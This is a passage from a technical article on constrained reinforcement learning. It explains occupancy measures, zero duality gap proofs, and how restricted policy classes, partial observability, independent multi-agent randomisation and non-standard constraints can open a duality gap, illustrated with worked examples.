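To see that nothing else is needed, take any non-negative solution ρ and define

π(a | s) = ρ(s, a) / Σ_b ρ(s, b)

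If the denominator is zero in some state, the agent never goes there, so the policy can choose any action. With this policy, the flow constraints become a system of equations in the state totals Σ_a ρ(s, a) alone, which has exactly one solution because γ is below 1. The state totals of ρ and those of the occupancy measure that π produces both solve this system, so they are equal. Szepesvári uses this argument in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* to show that stationary policies are enough. A policy that uses its whole history, or tosses a coin at the start, also has an occupancy measure that satisfies the flow constraints, so the formula gives a stationary policy with the same expected reward and cost.

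Occupancy measures are solutions of linear equations, and any weighted average of two such measures is another, so the set of occupancy measures is convex. Expected cost and reward are linear in the occupancy measure ρ, and a linear map takes line segments to line segments, so the set of achievable cost and reward values is also convex.

### What the averaged policy looks like

For an even mixture of two policies, the formula averages their action probabilities in each state, weighted by how much discounted time each policy spends there. These weights can be very unequal. Suppose a robot starts in room L and can stay or move to room R. One policy stays in L forever, while the other moves to R at once and stays there. At γ = 0.99, the first policy spends all its discounted time in L and the second spends 1%. The stationary policy that matches the even mixture therefore moves from L with probability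 0.01/1.01, or about 1% per step. Averaging the action probabilities without the weights would give 50%, and the robot would leave L almost immediately.

Two policies with the same occupancy measure have the same expected totals, but the spread of those totals can differ. Suppose a robot has one state, in which a fast step costs 1 and a careful step costs 0, again with γ = 0.99. If it tosses a fair coin once and repeats the chosen step forever, its discounted cost is either 0 or 100, with mean 50 and standard deviation 50. If it tosses the coin at every step, the mean is still 50 but the standard deviation is about 3.5.

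*On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs* (Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum, 2008) describes the set of occupancy measures for finite problems as a convex polytope, a shape with flat faces and finitely many corners. The corners correspond to deterministic stationary policies. With one budget, the achievable set is therefore a polygon, and v consists of straight pieces. With K budgets, some optimal policy is a mixture of at most K + 1 deterministic policies. Denardo and colleagues add that these policies can be ordered so that each differs from the next in only one state.

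With a single budget, some optimal stationary policy therefore randomises in at most one state, and only between two actions there. The gate policy p = 1/2, q = 1 has this form. Piunovskiy and Zhang extend the K + 1 result to much more general state and action spaces.

### The linear-programming proof

Because everything is linear in ρ, a finite constrained MDP becomes a linear program:

maximise (1/(1 − γ)) Σ r(s, a) ρ(s, a)

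subject to the flow constraints, ρ ≥ 0, and (1/(1 − γ)) Σ c(s, a) ρ(s, a) ≤ d

The zero gap now follows from linear-programming duality. If we attach a multiplier λ to the budget and keep the flow constraints in place, the optimum equals the minimum over λ of the highest value of R − λ(C − d) over all valid ρ. Every valid ρ belongs to a policy, so that highest value is the dual function g(λ), and its minimum over λ is the dual value. Yu, Baek and Lee (2026) set out the same steps for long-run average reward in *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs*. As with any finite linear program, the proof requires a feasible policy but not a strictly feasible one.

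Altman took this approach in *Denumerable Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Finite Approximations* (1994), using occupancy measures and a linear program for discounted problems with countably many states. In a 1998 paper, Altman showed that the linear programs for such problems have no duality gap under suitable conditions. Recent papers still rely on Altman's work. *LOLLA* (2026), which trains a controller for radio links, takes its zero-gap result from Altman's 1999 book. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites Altman for the fact that the best policy in a constrained MDP generally has to randomise.

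Solving the linear program directly is practical only for small problems, because it has a variable for every state-action pair and needs all the transition probabilities. Nobody can write those down for a robot that sees through a camera. Training with a multiplier needs only a reinforcement learning algorithm and a measurement of cost. Because the gap is zero, both methods have the same optimal value, but training with a multiplier is not guaranteed to return the optimal policy.

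### Paternain and colleagues' theorem, step by step

Paternain and colleagues allow states and actions to vary continuously within closed, bounded sets, so a linear program would have infinitely many variables. They prove in Theorem 1 that the duality gap is zero if rewards and costs are bounded and a strictly feasible policy exists. The proof goes as follows in terms of the curve v.

1. A standard result in convex analysis says that the gap is zero if v is concave and strict feasibility holds. It remains to prove that v is concave.
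2. Choose two budgets, b₁ and b₂, and a weight w between 0 and 1. If no policy can meet one of the budgets, v is minus infinity there and the inequality for concavity holds trivially. Otherwise, let π₁ and π₂ be the best policies for the two budgets, with occupancy measures ρ₁ and ρ₂.
3. Write the expected reward as an average over infinitely long runs. Bounded rewards allow the average and the sum over time to change places. The reward at step t does not depend on anything later, so the later steps drop out. What remains is the linear formula for reward in terms of ρ, and the same works for cost.
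4. The set of occupancy measures is convex, so some policy has the occupancy measure wρ₁ + (1 − w)ρ₂.
5. By linearity, this policy costs at most wb₁ + (1 − w)b₂ and earns wv(b₁) + (1 − w)v(b₂). The best reward at the averaged budget is at least that, so v is concave.

The proof depends mainly on step 4, which Paternain and colleagues take from Borkar's 1988 paper. Piunovskiy and Zhang list Borkar's founding work among studies with finitely or countably many states, so the citation may not cover continuous ones. The step still holds, because Piunovskiy and Zhang note that the probability distributions over whole runs form a convex set in general state spaces too, and averaging two of these distributions averages their occupancy measures. Step 2 assumes that a best policy exists for each budget. If none exists, policies that come arbitrarily close to the best reward work equally well.

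For finite problems, Theorem 1 is weaker than the linear-programming result, because it assumes strict feasibility and the older proof does not. It contributes a short argument that covers continuous states and actions and that reinforcement learning researchers can apply directly. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025), for example, holds some auxiliary variables fixed, rewrites its problem with new bounded reward functions, and cites the theorem.

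Paternain and colleagues also ran a small simulation in which an agent had to cross a grid to reach a goal, using either an unsafe bridge on the shortest path or a safe one that required a detour. The constraint was to avoid the unsafe bridge with 99% probability, and the policy was a table covering every state and action. The measured duality gap effectively vanished when they found the exact Lagrangian maximiser at each multiplier, and it shrank more slowly when they took one policy-gradient step per multiplier update. The agent learned to use the safe bridge in both cases. The theorem already guarantees a zero gap for such a table, so the simulation mainly shows how error from inexact training can be mistaken for a duality gap.

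### What strict feasibility is for

Strict feasibility has two uses in these proofs, only one of which concerns the gap. It places the budget strictly inside the range of budgets where v is finite, and v is continuous there because it is concave. *In-Context Pure Exploration in Continuous Decision Spaces* (2026) points out that it is enough for v not to jump at the budget itself, which is a weaker condition.

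Such a jump is possible in a continuous problem with bounded rewards. Suppose a robot chooses a speed x between 0 and 1 for a single step. The cost is x, and the reward is 1 at any positive speed and 0 at rest. With a budget of zero, the robot must stay at rest, so its reward is 0. But for any multiplier λ, the Lagrangian 1 − λx approaches 1 as the positive speed x approaches 0. The dual value is therefore 1, and the gap is also 1, even though the achievable set is convex. With any positive budget, the best reward is 1 and the gap is zero.

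In a finite problem the achievable set is a polygon that includes its edges, so v cannot jump. Strict feasibility is then needed only to bound the multiplier, and Yu and colleagues use it only for that.

*A Measure-Theoretic Formulation of Behavioral Systems* (2026) separates the two uses in the same way and applies the distinction to equality constraints. A cost of exactly d requires both C ≤ d and C ≥ d. No policy can satisfy both strictly, so strict feasibility always fails, but the gap is still zero in the paper's setting.

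### The assumptions

The agent must observe the full state, because the formula for π(a | s) gives a separate action distribution for each state. For example, an agent that cannot tell which gate it is facing cannot follow the policy p = 1/2, q = 1.

Reward and cost must have the same discount factor because the occupancy measure ρ depends on γ. With two discount factors, each policy has two occupancy measures, and a stationary policy that matches the required average for one may not match it for the other.

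Rewards and costs must be bounded. They always are when there are finitely many states and actions. In continuous problems, the boundedness assumption justifies step 3 of the proof.

The constraints must limit expected totals. The two coin-tossing robots have the same occupancy measure ρ but very different chances of a cost above 60, so no formula in ρ alone can express a limit on that chance or on the average cost of the worst episodes.

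The argument also works without a discount in fixed-length episodes if the policy can see the time step, because the time step can then be part of the state. The flow constraints run forward from the first step to the last, and the rest of the argument is unchanged.

Episodes with no fixed end are harder to handle. Dufour and Piunovskiy (2013), in *The Expected Total Cost Criterion for Markov Decision Processes Under Constraints*, study total cost over an infinite horizon, where expected visit counts can be infinite and a solution of the linear program may not correspond to any policy. For example, the undiscounted equations allow any amount of flow around a loop of states that is unreachable from the start. Discounting rules this out, because the flow would shrink by a factor of γ on every step with nothing to replace it. Dufour and Piunovskiy show that, under some technical conditions,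 the linear program still gives the correct optimal value and a stationary policy attains it.

With long-run average reward, the set of occupancy measures can lose its convexity. Suppose the robot in room L can also return from R. It can spend all its time in L, or move once and spend practically all its time in R. To split its time evenly under a stationary policy, it has to keep moving between the rooms. If it moves with a small probability ε at each step, it spends half its time in each room, but a fraction ε of its steps are moves, and it can make that fraction as small as it likes but never zero.

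The midpoint between the two extreme policies is therefore missing from the set. Yu and colleagues prove that the gap is still zero if the problem is feasible and the MDP is weakly communicating, which roughly means that the agent can travel between all the states that matter in the long run. The set may lack some boundary points of the polytope, but it contains every corner and the whole interior. The corners are enough to give the right dual function, and interior points come arbitrarily close to the best constrained reward. Yu and colleagues leave open whether the gap is zero for stationary policies in MDPs that are not weakly communicating.

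Finally, training must be able to produce every randomised policy. Step 4 shows that some policy has the averaged occupancy measure, but not that a particular neural network can represent it. Paternain and colleagues prove an approximate version of the theorem for networks that can come close to any policy. They acknowledge that most networks in use can't do this, since they output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions.

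## How restricting the policies opens a gap

The zero-gap proofs assume that training can produce every randomised policy. In practice, an operator may forbid random choices, an agent may be unable to distinguish two situations that call for different actions, and a neural network can represent only some of the possible tables of action probabilities. Each of these restrictions can remove the intermediate policies that make the achievable set convex.

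Restricting the policies never raises the best reward achievable within the budget and often lowers it, but it may leave the dual value unchanged. In a finite, fully observed MDP, some deterministic policy maximises the Lagrangian at each multiplier. If the restricted class still contains such a policy for every multiplier, the dual function stays the same, and the duality gap grows by the amount of reward lost to the restriction.

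### Forbidding random choices

With S states and A actions there are A^S deterministic stationary policies, so the achievable set is finite. For every multiplier, one of its points maximises the Lagrangian, so the duality gap equals the reward the operator gives up by forbidding randomisation.

Operators may have good reasons to give up randomization. Szepesvári points out in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* that randomly choosing what each visitor to a website sees raises questions of accountability. Controlled pseudorandom numbers would make the behaviour reproducible, but the operator would still have to explain to two customers why the site treated them differently.

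Forbidding an agent to randomise can reduce its expected reward by almost the whole range that policies can earn. In Szepesvári's two-state example, an agent starts in room L with probability 0.51, say, and otherwise in room R, and only its first step counts. In L it can stay, for no reward and no cost, or move to R, for a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. In R it can only stay, for a reward of 1 and a cost of −1. The budget for expected cost is zero. An agent that moves from L with probability 0.96 just meets the budget and earns 0.98 on average. An agent that can't randomise has to stay in L, because always moving would put it 0.02 over budget. It then earns 0.49 on average, the lowest of any policy.

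The gap is smaller when no single decision affects the reward much. With one budget, some optimal policy randomises in only one state, between two actions. Müller and Montúfar (2021) show in *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* that if two policies differ in a single state, shifting probability from one to the other moves the occupancy measure along a straight segment. The optimal policy's occupancy measure therefore lies on a segment between those of two deterministic policies, at least one of which meets the budget. The gap cannot exceed the difference in reward between these two policies.

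Suppose a delivery robot passes ten junctions, each with a shortcut that adds 6 to the reward and 1 to the cost, and the budget is 3.5. Randomised policies can gain up to 21 from the shortcuts and deterministic policies up to 18, so the gap is 3. If there is only one junction, with a shortcut that adds 60 to the reward and 10 to the cost, randomised policies can still gain 21, but a deterministic policy cannot take the shortcut and gains nothing.

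### The search for the best deterministic policy

Lagrange multipliers yield only policies on the envelope, but the best deterministic policy for a given budget is often below it. Feinberg (2000) proved in *Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles* that finding this policy is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time.

The proof turns a classic puzzle into a constrained MDP. A Hamiltonian cycle is a round trip through a network of one-way streets that visits every junction exactly once. In Szepesvári's version of the proof, junctions are states and streets are actions, and the agent pays 1 each time it leaves the junction where it started. A deterministic agent that never gets back there pays 1 in total. One that returns every m steps pays

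1 + γᵐ + γ²ᵐ + … = 1/(1 − γᵐ)

With five junctions and γ = 1/2, a loop of three streets has a cost of 1.143, a loop of four has a cost of 1.067, and a loop of all five has a cost of 32/31, or about 1.032. An upper and a lower limit can together force the cost to be exactly 32/31, and then the only feasible deterministic policies are Hamiltonian cycles. A fast method for finding feasible deterministic policies would therefore find Hamiltonian cycles just as quickly. Randomised policies avoid this difficulty because an agent can average 32/31 by mixing a short loop with a route that never returns to the start, even if no Hamiltonian cycle exists.

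With a single budget, ordinary reinforcement learning can easily find a feasible policy by minimising the cost, but finding the best one is still hard. Suppose the agent also earns 1 each time it leaves the start, and the budget is 32/31. Every shorter loop exceeds the budget, so the best deterministic policy earns 32/31 if a Hamiltonian cycle exists and at most 1 otherwise.

Approximate solutions can be computed efficiently if the policy may use its history. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) gives an algorithm for fixed-length episodes with one constraint. The algorithm looks for the lowest-cost way to earn at least a given reward, working backwards from the end of the episode. At each step, it chooses an action and a reward target for every possible next state, so that the immediate reward plus the average target reaches the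 current target. It rounds the targets down to a grid to limit their number. The resulting policy stays within the budget and earns at most ε less than the best deterministic policy.

The algorithm's running time grows as H⁷S⁵A r³/ε³, where H is the episode length and r the largest reward per step. For ten steps, ten states, four actions, rewards up to 1 and ε = 0.1, this gives 4 × 10¹⁵ operations, ignoring constant factors. The algorithm also needs all the transition probabilities, so its value is more theoretical than practical. McMahan notes that with two budgets, even finding a feasible deterministic policy is NP-hard.

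In the street puzzle with 50 junctions and γ = 0.98, the best deterministic stationary policy earns about 1.57 if there is a Hamiltonian cycle and at most 1 if there is none. Any method that reliably came within 0.5 of the best such policy would solve the puzzle, so approximating it this closely is NP-hard too. The argument doesn't apply to an agent with memory, because that agent can leave a junction by a different street on its second visit.

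### Two gates that look the same

In the two-gate problem, passing gate 1 incurs a cost of 1 and passing both gates earns a reward of 1. Now suppose that the gates look identical and the agent has no memory, so it must pass each gate with the same probability p. Its expected cost is p and its expected reward is p².

With a budget of 0.3, the best choice is p = 0.3, which earns 0.09. An agent that could tell the gates apart would pass gate 1 with probability 0.3, always pass gate 2, and earn 0.3.

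No multiplier makes p = 0.3 optimal. The penalised reward p² − λp is convex in p, so its maximum is at p = 0 or p = 1. If λ is below 1, the maximiser is p = 1, which uses more than three times the budget, and if λ is above 1, it is p = 0. The dual function is max(0, 1 − λ) + 0.3λ, the same as when the agent could tell the gates apart, because "always go" and "never go" are still available. Its minimum is 0.3, at λ = 1, so the gap is 0.3 − 0.3² = 0.21.

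The slope of p² at p = 0.3 is 0.6, and this local multiplier predicts the value of extra budget better than the dual multiplier of 1. Raising the budget from 0.3 to 0.31 raises the best reward by 0.0061, compared with predictions of 0.006 from the local multiplier and 0.01 from the dual multiplier. But training with λ = 0.6 does not produce p = 0.3, because training maximizes the Lagrangian and p = 0.3 gives its lowest value in the range. Augmented Lagrangian methods add a penalty on the squared violation, which can turn such a point into a maximum.

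Restricting the policies can reduce the reward by more than the duality gap. If the agent instead earns 1 for passing gate 1 and then stopping at gate 2, its reward is p(1 − p), which is concave in p. At λ = 0.4 the penalised reward is highest at exactly p = 0.3, so the multiplier selects that policy and the gap is zero. The agent still earns only 0.21, whereas an agent that could tell the gates apart would earn 0.3. The restricted class excludes the best deterministic policy, "pass gate 1, stop at gate 2", so the dual value falls along with the reward.

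| What earns the reward | Best reward, any policy | Best reward, same p at both gates | Dual value, same p | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing both gates | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.3 | 0.21 |
| Passing gate 1, stopping at gate 2 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0 |

A zero gap therefore shows only that a multiplier can reach the best reward available within the policy class, not that the class is good.

A similar restriction arises when an operator wants to combine a few existing policies that it trusts. Banijamali, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizing over a Restricted Policy Class in MDPs*, study agents that draw one of several base policies at every step, always with the same weights. If the base policies are "always go" and "never go", this is the identical-gates problem. With a weight of 0.3 on "always go", the agent earns 0.09, but it would earn 0.3 if it drew once at the start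 of the episode and kept that policy throughout.

Banijamali and colleagues prove that finding the best weights is NP-hard even without a budget. They assign each base policy to a vertex of a graph, and the agent incurs a loss if two successive draws give the same vertex or two neighbouring ones. The loss is lowest when the weights are spread evenly over the largest set of vertices with no edges between them, and finding that set is a standard NP-hard problem. For policy classes like this one, even maximising the Lagrangian at a single fixed multiplier can be intractable.

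### Memoryless policies and curved constraints

In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent receives an observation that may not identify the state. A memoryless policy chooses its action from the current observation alone. With full observation, linear equations describe the occupancy measures. Müller and Montúfar show that restricting the agent to memoryless policies adds polynomial constraints, whose degree grows with the number of states that can produce the same observation.

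The simplest case is a "blind" agent, which receives the same observation in every state. With two actions, a and b, its occupancy measure ρ must satisfy the following equation for every pair of states s and s′:

ρ(s, a) ρ(s′, b) = ρ(s, b) ρ(s′, a)

For the identical gates, the expected counts are p for passing gate 1, 1 − p for stopping there, p² for passing gate 2 and p(1 − p) for stopping there. Both sides of the equation equal p²(1 − p). Averaging the counts for "always go" and "never go" gives 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 and 0, which makes the left side 0 and the right side 1/4. This average of two valid occupancy measures is therefore not valid, so the convexity step in the zero-gap proof fails.

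Expected reward and cost are still linear in ρ, so a budget adds one linear inequality to the polynomial constraints. *Solving infinite-horizon POMDPs with memoryless stochastic policies in state-action space* (2022) treats reward maximisation as a polynomial program with such constraints. In a small problem, a solver could add the budget to this program and look for the constrained optimum without a multiplier. The approach scales badly. By Müller and Montúfar's formula, each polynomial has about 2.6 million terms if ten states share an observation and there are four actions. Their exact polynomial description also assumes that every policy visits every state with positive probability.

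Hidden states also make the training step less reliable. In fully observed MDPs, under mild conditions, any policy where the gradient is zero is globally optimal, but Müller and Montúfar give examples of blind agents with separate local maxima at the two ends of the policy range. The identical gates also have two such maxima. At λ = 0.9, gradient ascent that starts below p = 0.45 ends at p = 0, where the Lagrangian is 0.27, although it is 0.37 at p = 1. An operator who mistook 0.27 for the dual function's value at this λ would have an estimate below the function's true minimum of 0.3.

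Memory can remove the restriction. An agent that remembers whether it has already passed a gate can tell the two gates apart. In general, an agent may need a long history to work out which state it is in, and for infinite horizons no algorithm can find the best policy with unlimited memory in every case. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) bounds the loss for agents that use only the most recent part of their history. Let δ be the error that this truncation introduces into expected reward and cost. Tightening the budget by δ guarantees that a policy which meets the tightened budget in the truncated model also meets the original budget in the real problem. If some policy originally had a slack of ξ, the lost reward is at most

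δ + 2δ / ((1 − γ)(ξ − 2δ))

The bound goes to zero as the history gets longer and δ shrinks. At γ = 0.9 and ξ = 0.1, it is about 2.5 for δ = 0.01 and 0.2 for δ = 0.001. With rewards of at most 1 per step, the discounted return at this γ is at most 10, so the guarantee is useful only when the truncation error is very small.

### Agents that randomise separately

Teams of agents face a related restriction when each agent randomizes independently, because the team cannot coordinate the random choices even if every agent sees the full state. Chen, Huang and Zhou (2024) prove in *On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that this independence puts quadratic constraints on the occupancy measure and can open a duality gap.

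In one example, two agents each choose 0 or 1 at every step and earn 1 if they match. Both kinds of match, 0-0 and 1-1, must happen at least 1/16 of the time. The discount factor is 1/2, so the highest possible return is 2. With a shared coin, the agents could reach this by always matching, half the time on 0 and half on 1. If they must randomize separately, the best they can do is each choose 0 with probability 1/4, or each with probability 3/4, which gives a return of 5/4. The dual value is still 2, so the gap is 3/4.

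The dual function is minimized when both multipliers are zero. An operator who used the multipliers to judge how much the two requirements reduce the return would conclude that they don't reduce it at all, but they reduce this pair of agents' return by 3/4. In Chen and colleagues' simulation, the multiplier method switched between both agents always choosing 0 and both always choosing 1, each of which breaks one of the requirements. A method that updated the policies directly, without multipliers, came close to 5/4. In another of their problems, the multiplier method found the optimum, while the direct method stayed far from feasible.

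*Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs* (2023) shows that strong duality can also hold for teams of cooperating agents under partial observation. Its algorithm computes a coordination policy for the whole team. The gap therefore depends on which joint policies the team can carry out. In the matching game, one shared coin is enough to close the gap.

### How closely a network must match an arbitrary policy

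A neural network computes its action probabilities from a limited set of parameters θ, so it may be unable to reproduce a given table exactly. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Average Reward Objective* (2024) notes that strong duality, which holds for the unrestricted problem, does not hold in general for such a class. Paternain and colleagues bound the damage by measuring the parametrisation gap, meaning how far an arbitrary policy may be from the closest one that the network can represent. A network is ε-universal if for every policy π there are parameters θ such that, in every state s,

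Σ_a | π(a | s) − π_θ(a | s) | ≤ ε

With continuous actions, an integral replaces the sum. The largest possible difference between two distributions on this scale is 2.

Small errors in the action probabilities add up over an episode, because a wrong action also leads to the wrong states. After t steps, the probabilities of the state-action pairs can be off by up to (t + 1)ε. The discounted average of these errors is at most ε/(1 − γ), so the two occupancy measures differ by at most that much.

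Theorem 2 of Paternain and colleagues turns this into a statement about the dual value. Let P* be the best reward of any policy within the budget, D_θ the dual value for the network, and B_r and B_c the largest reward and cost per step in absolute value. As printed, the theorem says

P* ≥ D_θ ≥ P* − (B_r + λ_ε B_c) ε/(1 − γ)

Here λ_ε is the best multiplier for the unrestricted problem with a budget that is tighter by B_c ε/(1 − γ).

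The theorem should have ε/(1 − γ)² in place of ε/(1 − γ), both in the bound and in the tightened budget. The occupancy measures in the lemma are normalised so that their entries add up to 1, while the returns in the theorem are ordinary discounted sums. Converting a difference in occupancy into a difference in return therefore takes another factor of 1/(1 − γ), which the proof leaves out.

The printed version fails in a small example. A robot earns 1 per step until it presses an off switch, and none of its actions has a cost. Suppose the network can represent any policy that presses the switch with a probability of at least 0.001 at each step, but none with a lower probability. There are only two actions, so the network is ε-universal with ε = 0.002. At γ = 0.99, a robot that never presses the switch earns 100, while the best policy the network can represent earns 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.999), or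 about 91. The printed theorem guarantees at least 99.8, and the corrected one guarantees at least 80.

*Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* also uses the single power in its own bound, which is valid only if its returns are normalised.

The correction matters most for long horizons. The table assumes rewards and costs between 0 and 1 per step and λ_ε = 4.

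| γ | Highest possible return | ε | Possible loss, as printed | Possible loss, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.01 | 5 | 500 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.001 | 0.5 | 50 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.0001 | 0.05 | 5 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.0001 | 0.5 | 500 |

The corrected bound is useless once (1 + λ_ε)ε reaches 1 − γ, because the loss it allows is then at least the highest possible return. At γ = 0.99 and λ_ε = 4, this happens at ε = 0.002. The bound is also useless if no policy can meet the tightened budget, because λ_ε is then infinite. With ε = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, the budget shrinks by 10 units of cost.

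The theorem compares the network's dual value with the best reward of any policy, and the duality gap is a different quantity, D_θ minus the best reward that the network itself can earn within the budget. For the identical gates, the dual value and the best reward of any policy are both 0.3, yet the gap is 0.21. For an ε-universal network, a short argument shows that the corrected bound covers the duality gap too:

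1. Let u = B_c ε/(1 − γ)², and take the best policy of any kind for the budget d − u.
2. Some setting of the network comes within ε of this policy. Its cost is higher by at most u, so it meets the original budget d, and its reward is lower by at most B_r ε/(1 − γ)².
3. The supporting line at d − u has slope λ_ε, so tightening the budget by u loses at most λ_ε u of reward.
4. The network can therefore earn at least P* − (B_r + λ_ε B_c) ε/(1 − γ)² within the budget. Since D_θ is at most P*, the gap is no larger than the amount subtracted.

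### Coarser policies in the gridworld

Paternain and colleagues varied the policy class in their bridge-crossing simulation. The agent earned 10 for reaching the goal and lost 1 for each step it spent elsewhere. When each cell had its own action probabilities and they maximised exactly, using a shortest-path algorithm, the duality gap was zero. They then merged cells into blocks and used one set of action probabilities per block. The gap grew as the blocks got larger, and with very coarse blocks the agent could not learn a successful policy.

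The paper presents the growing gap as an instance of Theorem 2, but the theorem cannot be used to predict it. As soon as two cells share their action probabilities, ε is at least 1, because no single distribution is at a distance of less than 1 from both "always left" and "always up". With four actions, choosing uniformly at random is within 1.5 of every policy, so ε stays between 1 and 1.5 however many cells the blocks contain. The bound is therefore vacuous at every level of merging. The simulation is better evidence about agents that cannot tell states apart, since merging cells has the same effect as making the gates identical, on a larger scale.

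### Can a large network make the gap negligible?

Paternain and colleagues argue that using a rich enough network opens almost no duality gap, since a bigger network can make ε as small as desired. They concede that this argument doesn't cover the common networks that output only a mean, or a mean and a variance.

Restricting the policies can greatly reduce the best reward achievable within a budget. Suppose a robot picks a speed x between 0 and 1 for a single step, with reward x² and cost x. If the network outputs only a speed, the best reward at a budget of 0.3 is 0.09, while choosing full speed 30% of the time and standing still otherwise would earn 0.3 on average. A network that also outputs a variance spreads its choices around a single peak, so it cannot split them between two separate speeds unless the environment clips choices outside the range to 0 or 1.

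There are good reasons to expect a small gap in many large models. Networks that assign a probability to each action on a finite list, as language models do with words, can approximate any distribution arbitrarily closely in any single state. In a finite problem with one budget, an optimal policy needs to randomise in only one state, so a flexible network may need little more than a good deterministic policy. The ε in the theorem is also a worst case over every policy and every state, including states the agent never visits, so the actual gap may be far smaller than the bound.

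Universality theorems show that some sufficiently large network with suitable parameters exists, but they don't give the value of ε for the network actually in use or show whether training has found the right parameters. When the input is a camera image, for example, the network may be unable to randomise in one state without changing its behaviour in similar-looking ones.

Known bounds shrink too slowly to help as the policy class's error falls. *Last-Iterate Convergence of General Parameterized Policies in Constrained MDPs* (2024) bounds the reward shortfall and the budget violation by the sum of two terms. More training can shrink the first, but the second grows as the sixth root of the policy class's error, so an error of one in a million still contributes 0.1, before constants. If the error is unknown, the paper suggests using an upper bound instead, such as one for two-layer networks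 that is inversely proportional to the eighth root of the network's width. With that bound, halving the second term would take a network 2⁴⁸ times as wide.

Applied work still relies on universality. *Safe and Sustainable Electric Bus Charging Scheduling with Constrained Hierarchical DRL* (Qi, Lei and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses it to argue that the gap is close to zero for networks that schedule the charging of a bus fleet. But its system sets each bus's charging power with a separate, decentralised policy. Separate policies cannot coordinate their random choices unless they share a random signal, however large the networks are.

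## Constraints that change what mixing policies can achieve

A duality gap can also arise with unrestricted policies if the constraint limits something other than an expected total. The zero-gap theorem holds for expected totals because mixing two policies averages their expected totals. We can test another kind of constraint by having the agent randomly pick one of two policies at the start of an episode and follow it throughout, then comparing the mixture's value on the constrained quantity with the average of the two policies' values.

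Suppose the constraint sets an upper limit on a cost. If the cost of a mixture of policies is no higher than the average of their individual costs, the best reward is still a concave function of the limit, so the duality gap is zero under strict feasibility. If the mixture's cost is higher than that average, a mixture of the best policies for two limits may exceed the average of those limits, and the duality gap can be positive even when every randomised policy is available.

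Passing the test guarantees a zero duality gap only if the policy class contains the mixtures. With an ordinary budget, every mixture has a stationary policy with the same expected cost and reward, but with other constraints there may be no such policy.

### Expectations over whole episodes

Drawing a policy at random at the start of each episode averages the policies' probabilities for every possible run. It therefore averages every expectation over runs, including the probability that an episode's total cost exceeds a threshold. If one policy never exceeds the threshold and another exceeds it in 20% of episodes, an even mixture exceeds it in 10%.

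An agent may need memory to make good use of a limit on how often its total cost exceeds a threshold. Suppose a robot has a 50% chance of a collision, with a cost of 1, on its first step, whatever it does. On its second step it can go fast, for a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, or stop, for no reward or cost. The total cost may exceed 1 in at most 10% of episodes. If the robot doesn't remember whether it collided, it can go fast only 20% of the time, for an expected reward of 0.2. If it remembers, it can always go fast after a clean first step and 20% of the time after a collision, which raises the expected reward to 0.6. Adding the running cost to the state gives the robot this memory. It also lets the limit be written as an ordinary limit on expected cost, using a new cost of 1 that applies once, when the total crosses the threshold.

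Mixing policies also averages their returns when the reward and cost have different discount factors, but stationary policies can then have a duality gap. Suppose a robot earns 1 and costs 1 on every step while it is switched on, and after any step it can switch itself off for good. The discount factor is 0.9 for the reward and 0.5 for the cost. A robot that never switches off has a total discounted cost of 2 and reward of 10, while one that switches off after the first step has a cost of 1 and reward of 1. With a budget of 1.5, the best stationary policy stays on with probability 2/3 after each step and earns 1/(1 − 0.9 × 2/3) = 2.5.

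An even mixture of the two extreme policies also has a cost of 1.5, but its reward is 5.5. This equals the dual value, reached at λ = 9, so the gap for stationary policies is 3. The robot can close the gap with one bit of memory by tossing a coin after its first step to decide whether to switch off, and never switching off later if it stays on. If the discount factors were equal, reward and cost would be the same number and there would be no gap.

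Feinberg's paper on Hamiltonian cycles proves that finding the best stationary policy is NP-hard when the discount factors differ, even if the policy may randomise. With a single discount factor, the hardness applied only to deterministic policies. The street puzzle from the previous section shows why. Suppose the agent earns 1 and pays 1 each time it leaves the starting junction, again with discount factors of 0.9 for reward and 0.5 for cost, and there are five junctions. If T is the random number of steps between departures, then

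reward = 1/(1 − E[0.9ᵀ]), cost = 1/(1 − E[0.5ᵀ])

The budget is 32/31, the cost when T is always 5. Since 0.5ᵀ equals 0.9ᵀ raised to a fixed power of about 6.6, Jensen's inequality implies that any randomness in T raises the cost relative to the reward. The reward within the budget is therefore at most 1/(1 − 0.9⁵), or about 2.44, and the agent reaches this maximum only if every round trip takes exactly five steps. A stationary policy that sometimes revisits a junction during a trip could repeat the same loop and take longer. To reach the maximum, a stationary policy must therefore visit five different junctions on every trip, which makes each trip a Hamiltonian cycle. This argument doesn't apply to an agent that counts its steps, because it can go round a short loop twice and still return in exactly five steps.

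*Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Gan and Mandal, 2026) limits the expected remaining cost after every history the agent might reach. If we multiply each limit by the probability of its history, it becomes a limit on an expectation over whole runs, so it passes the mixing test. However, there is one limit for every history, so using a separate multiplier for each is impractical.

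In Gan and Mandal's example, the agent starts in one of two states with equal probability, then moves to a third, where one action has reward 1 and cost 1. The cost limit is 0 from the first starting state and 1 from the second. A stationary policy can't take the action without violating the first limit, so it earns nothing, while an agent that remembers where it started can earn γ/2. Gan and Mandal prove that even approximating the best stationary policy is NP-hard, but that a near-optimal policy with memory can be computed in polynomial time if small constraint violations are acceptable. Their agent keeps a target for its remaining reward and cost instead of the whole history.

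### Worst-case limits over uncertain dynamics

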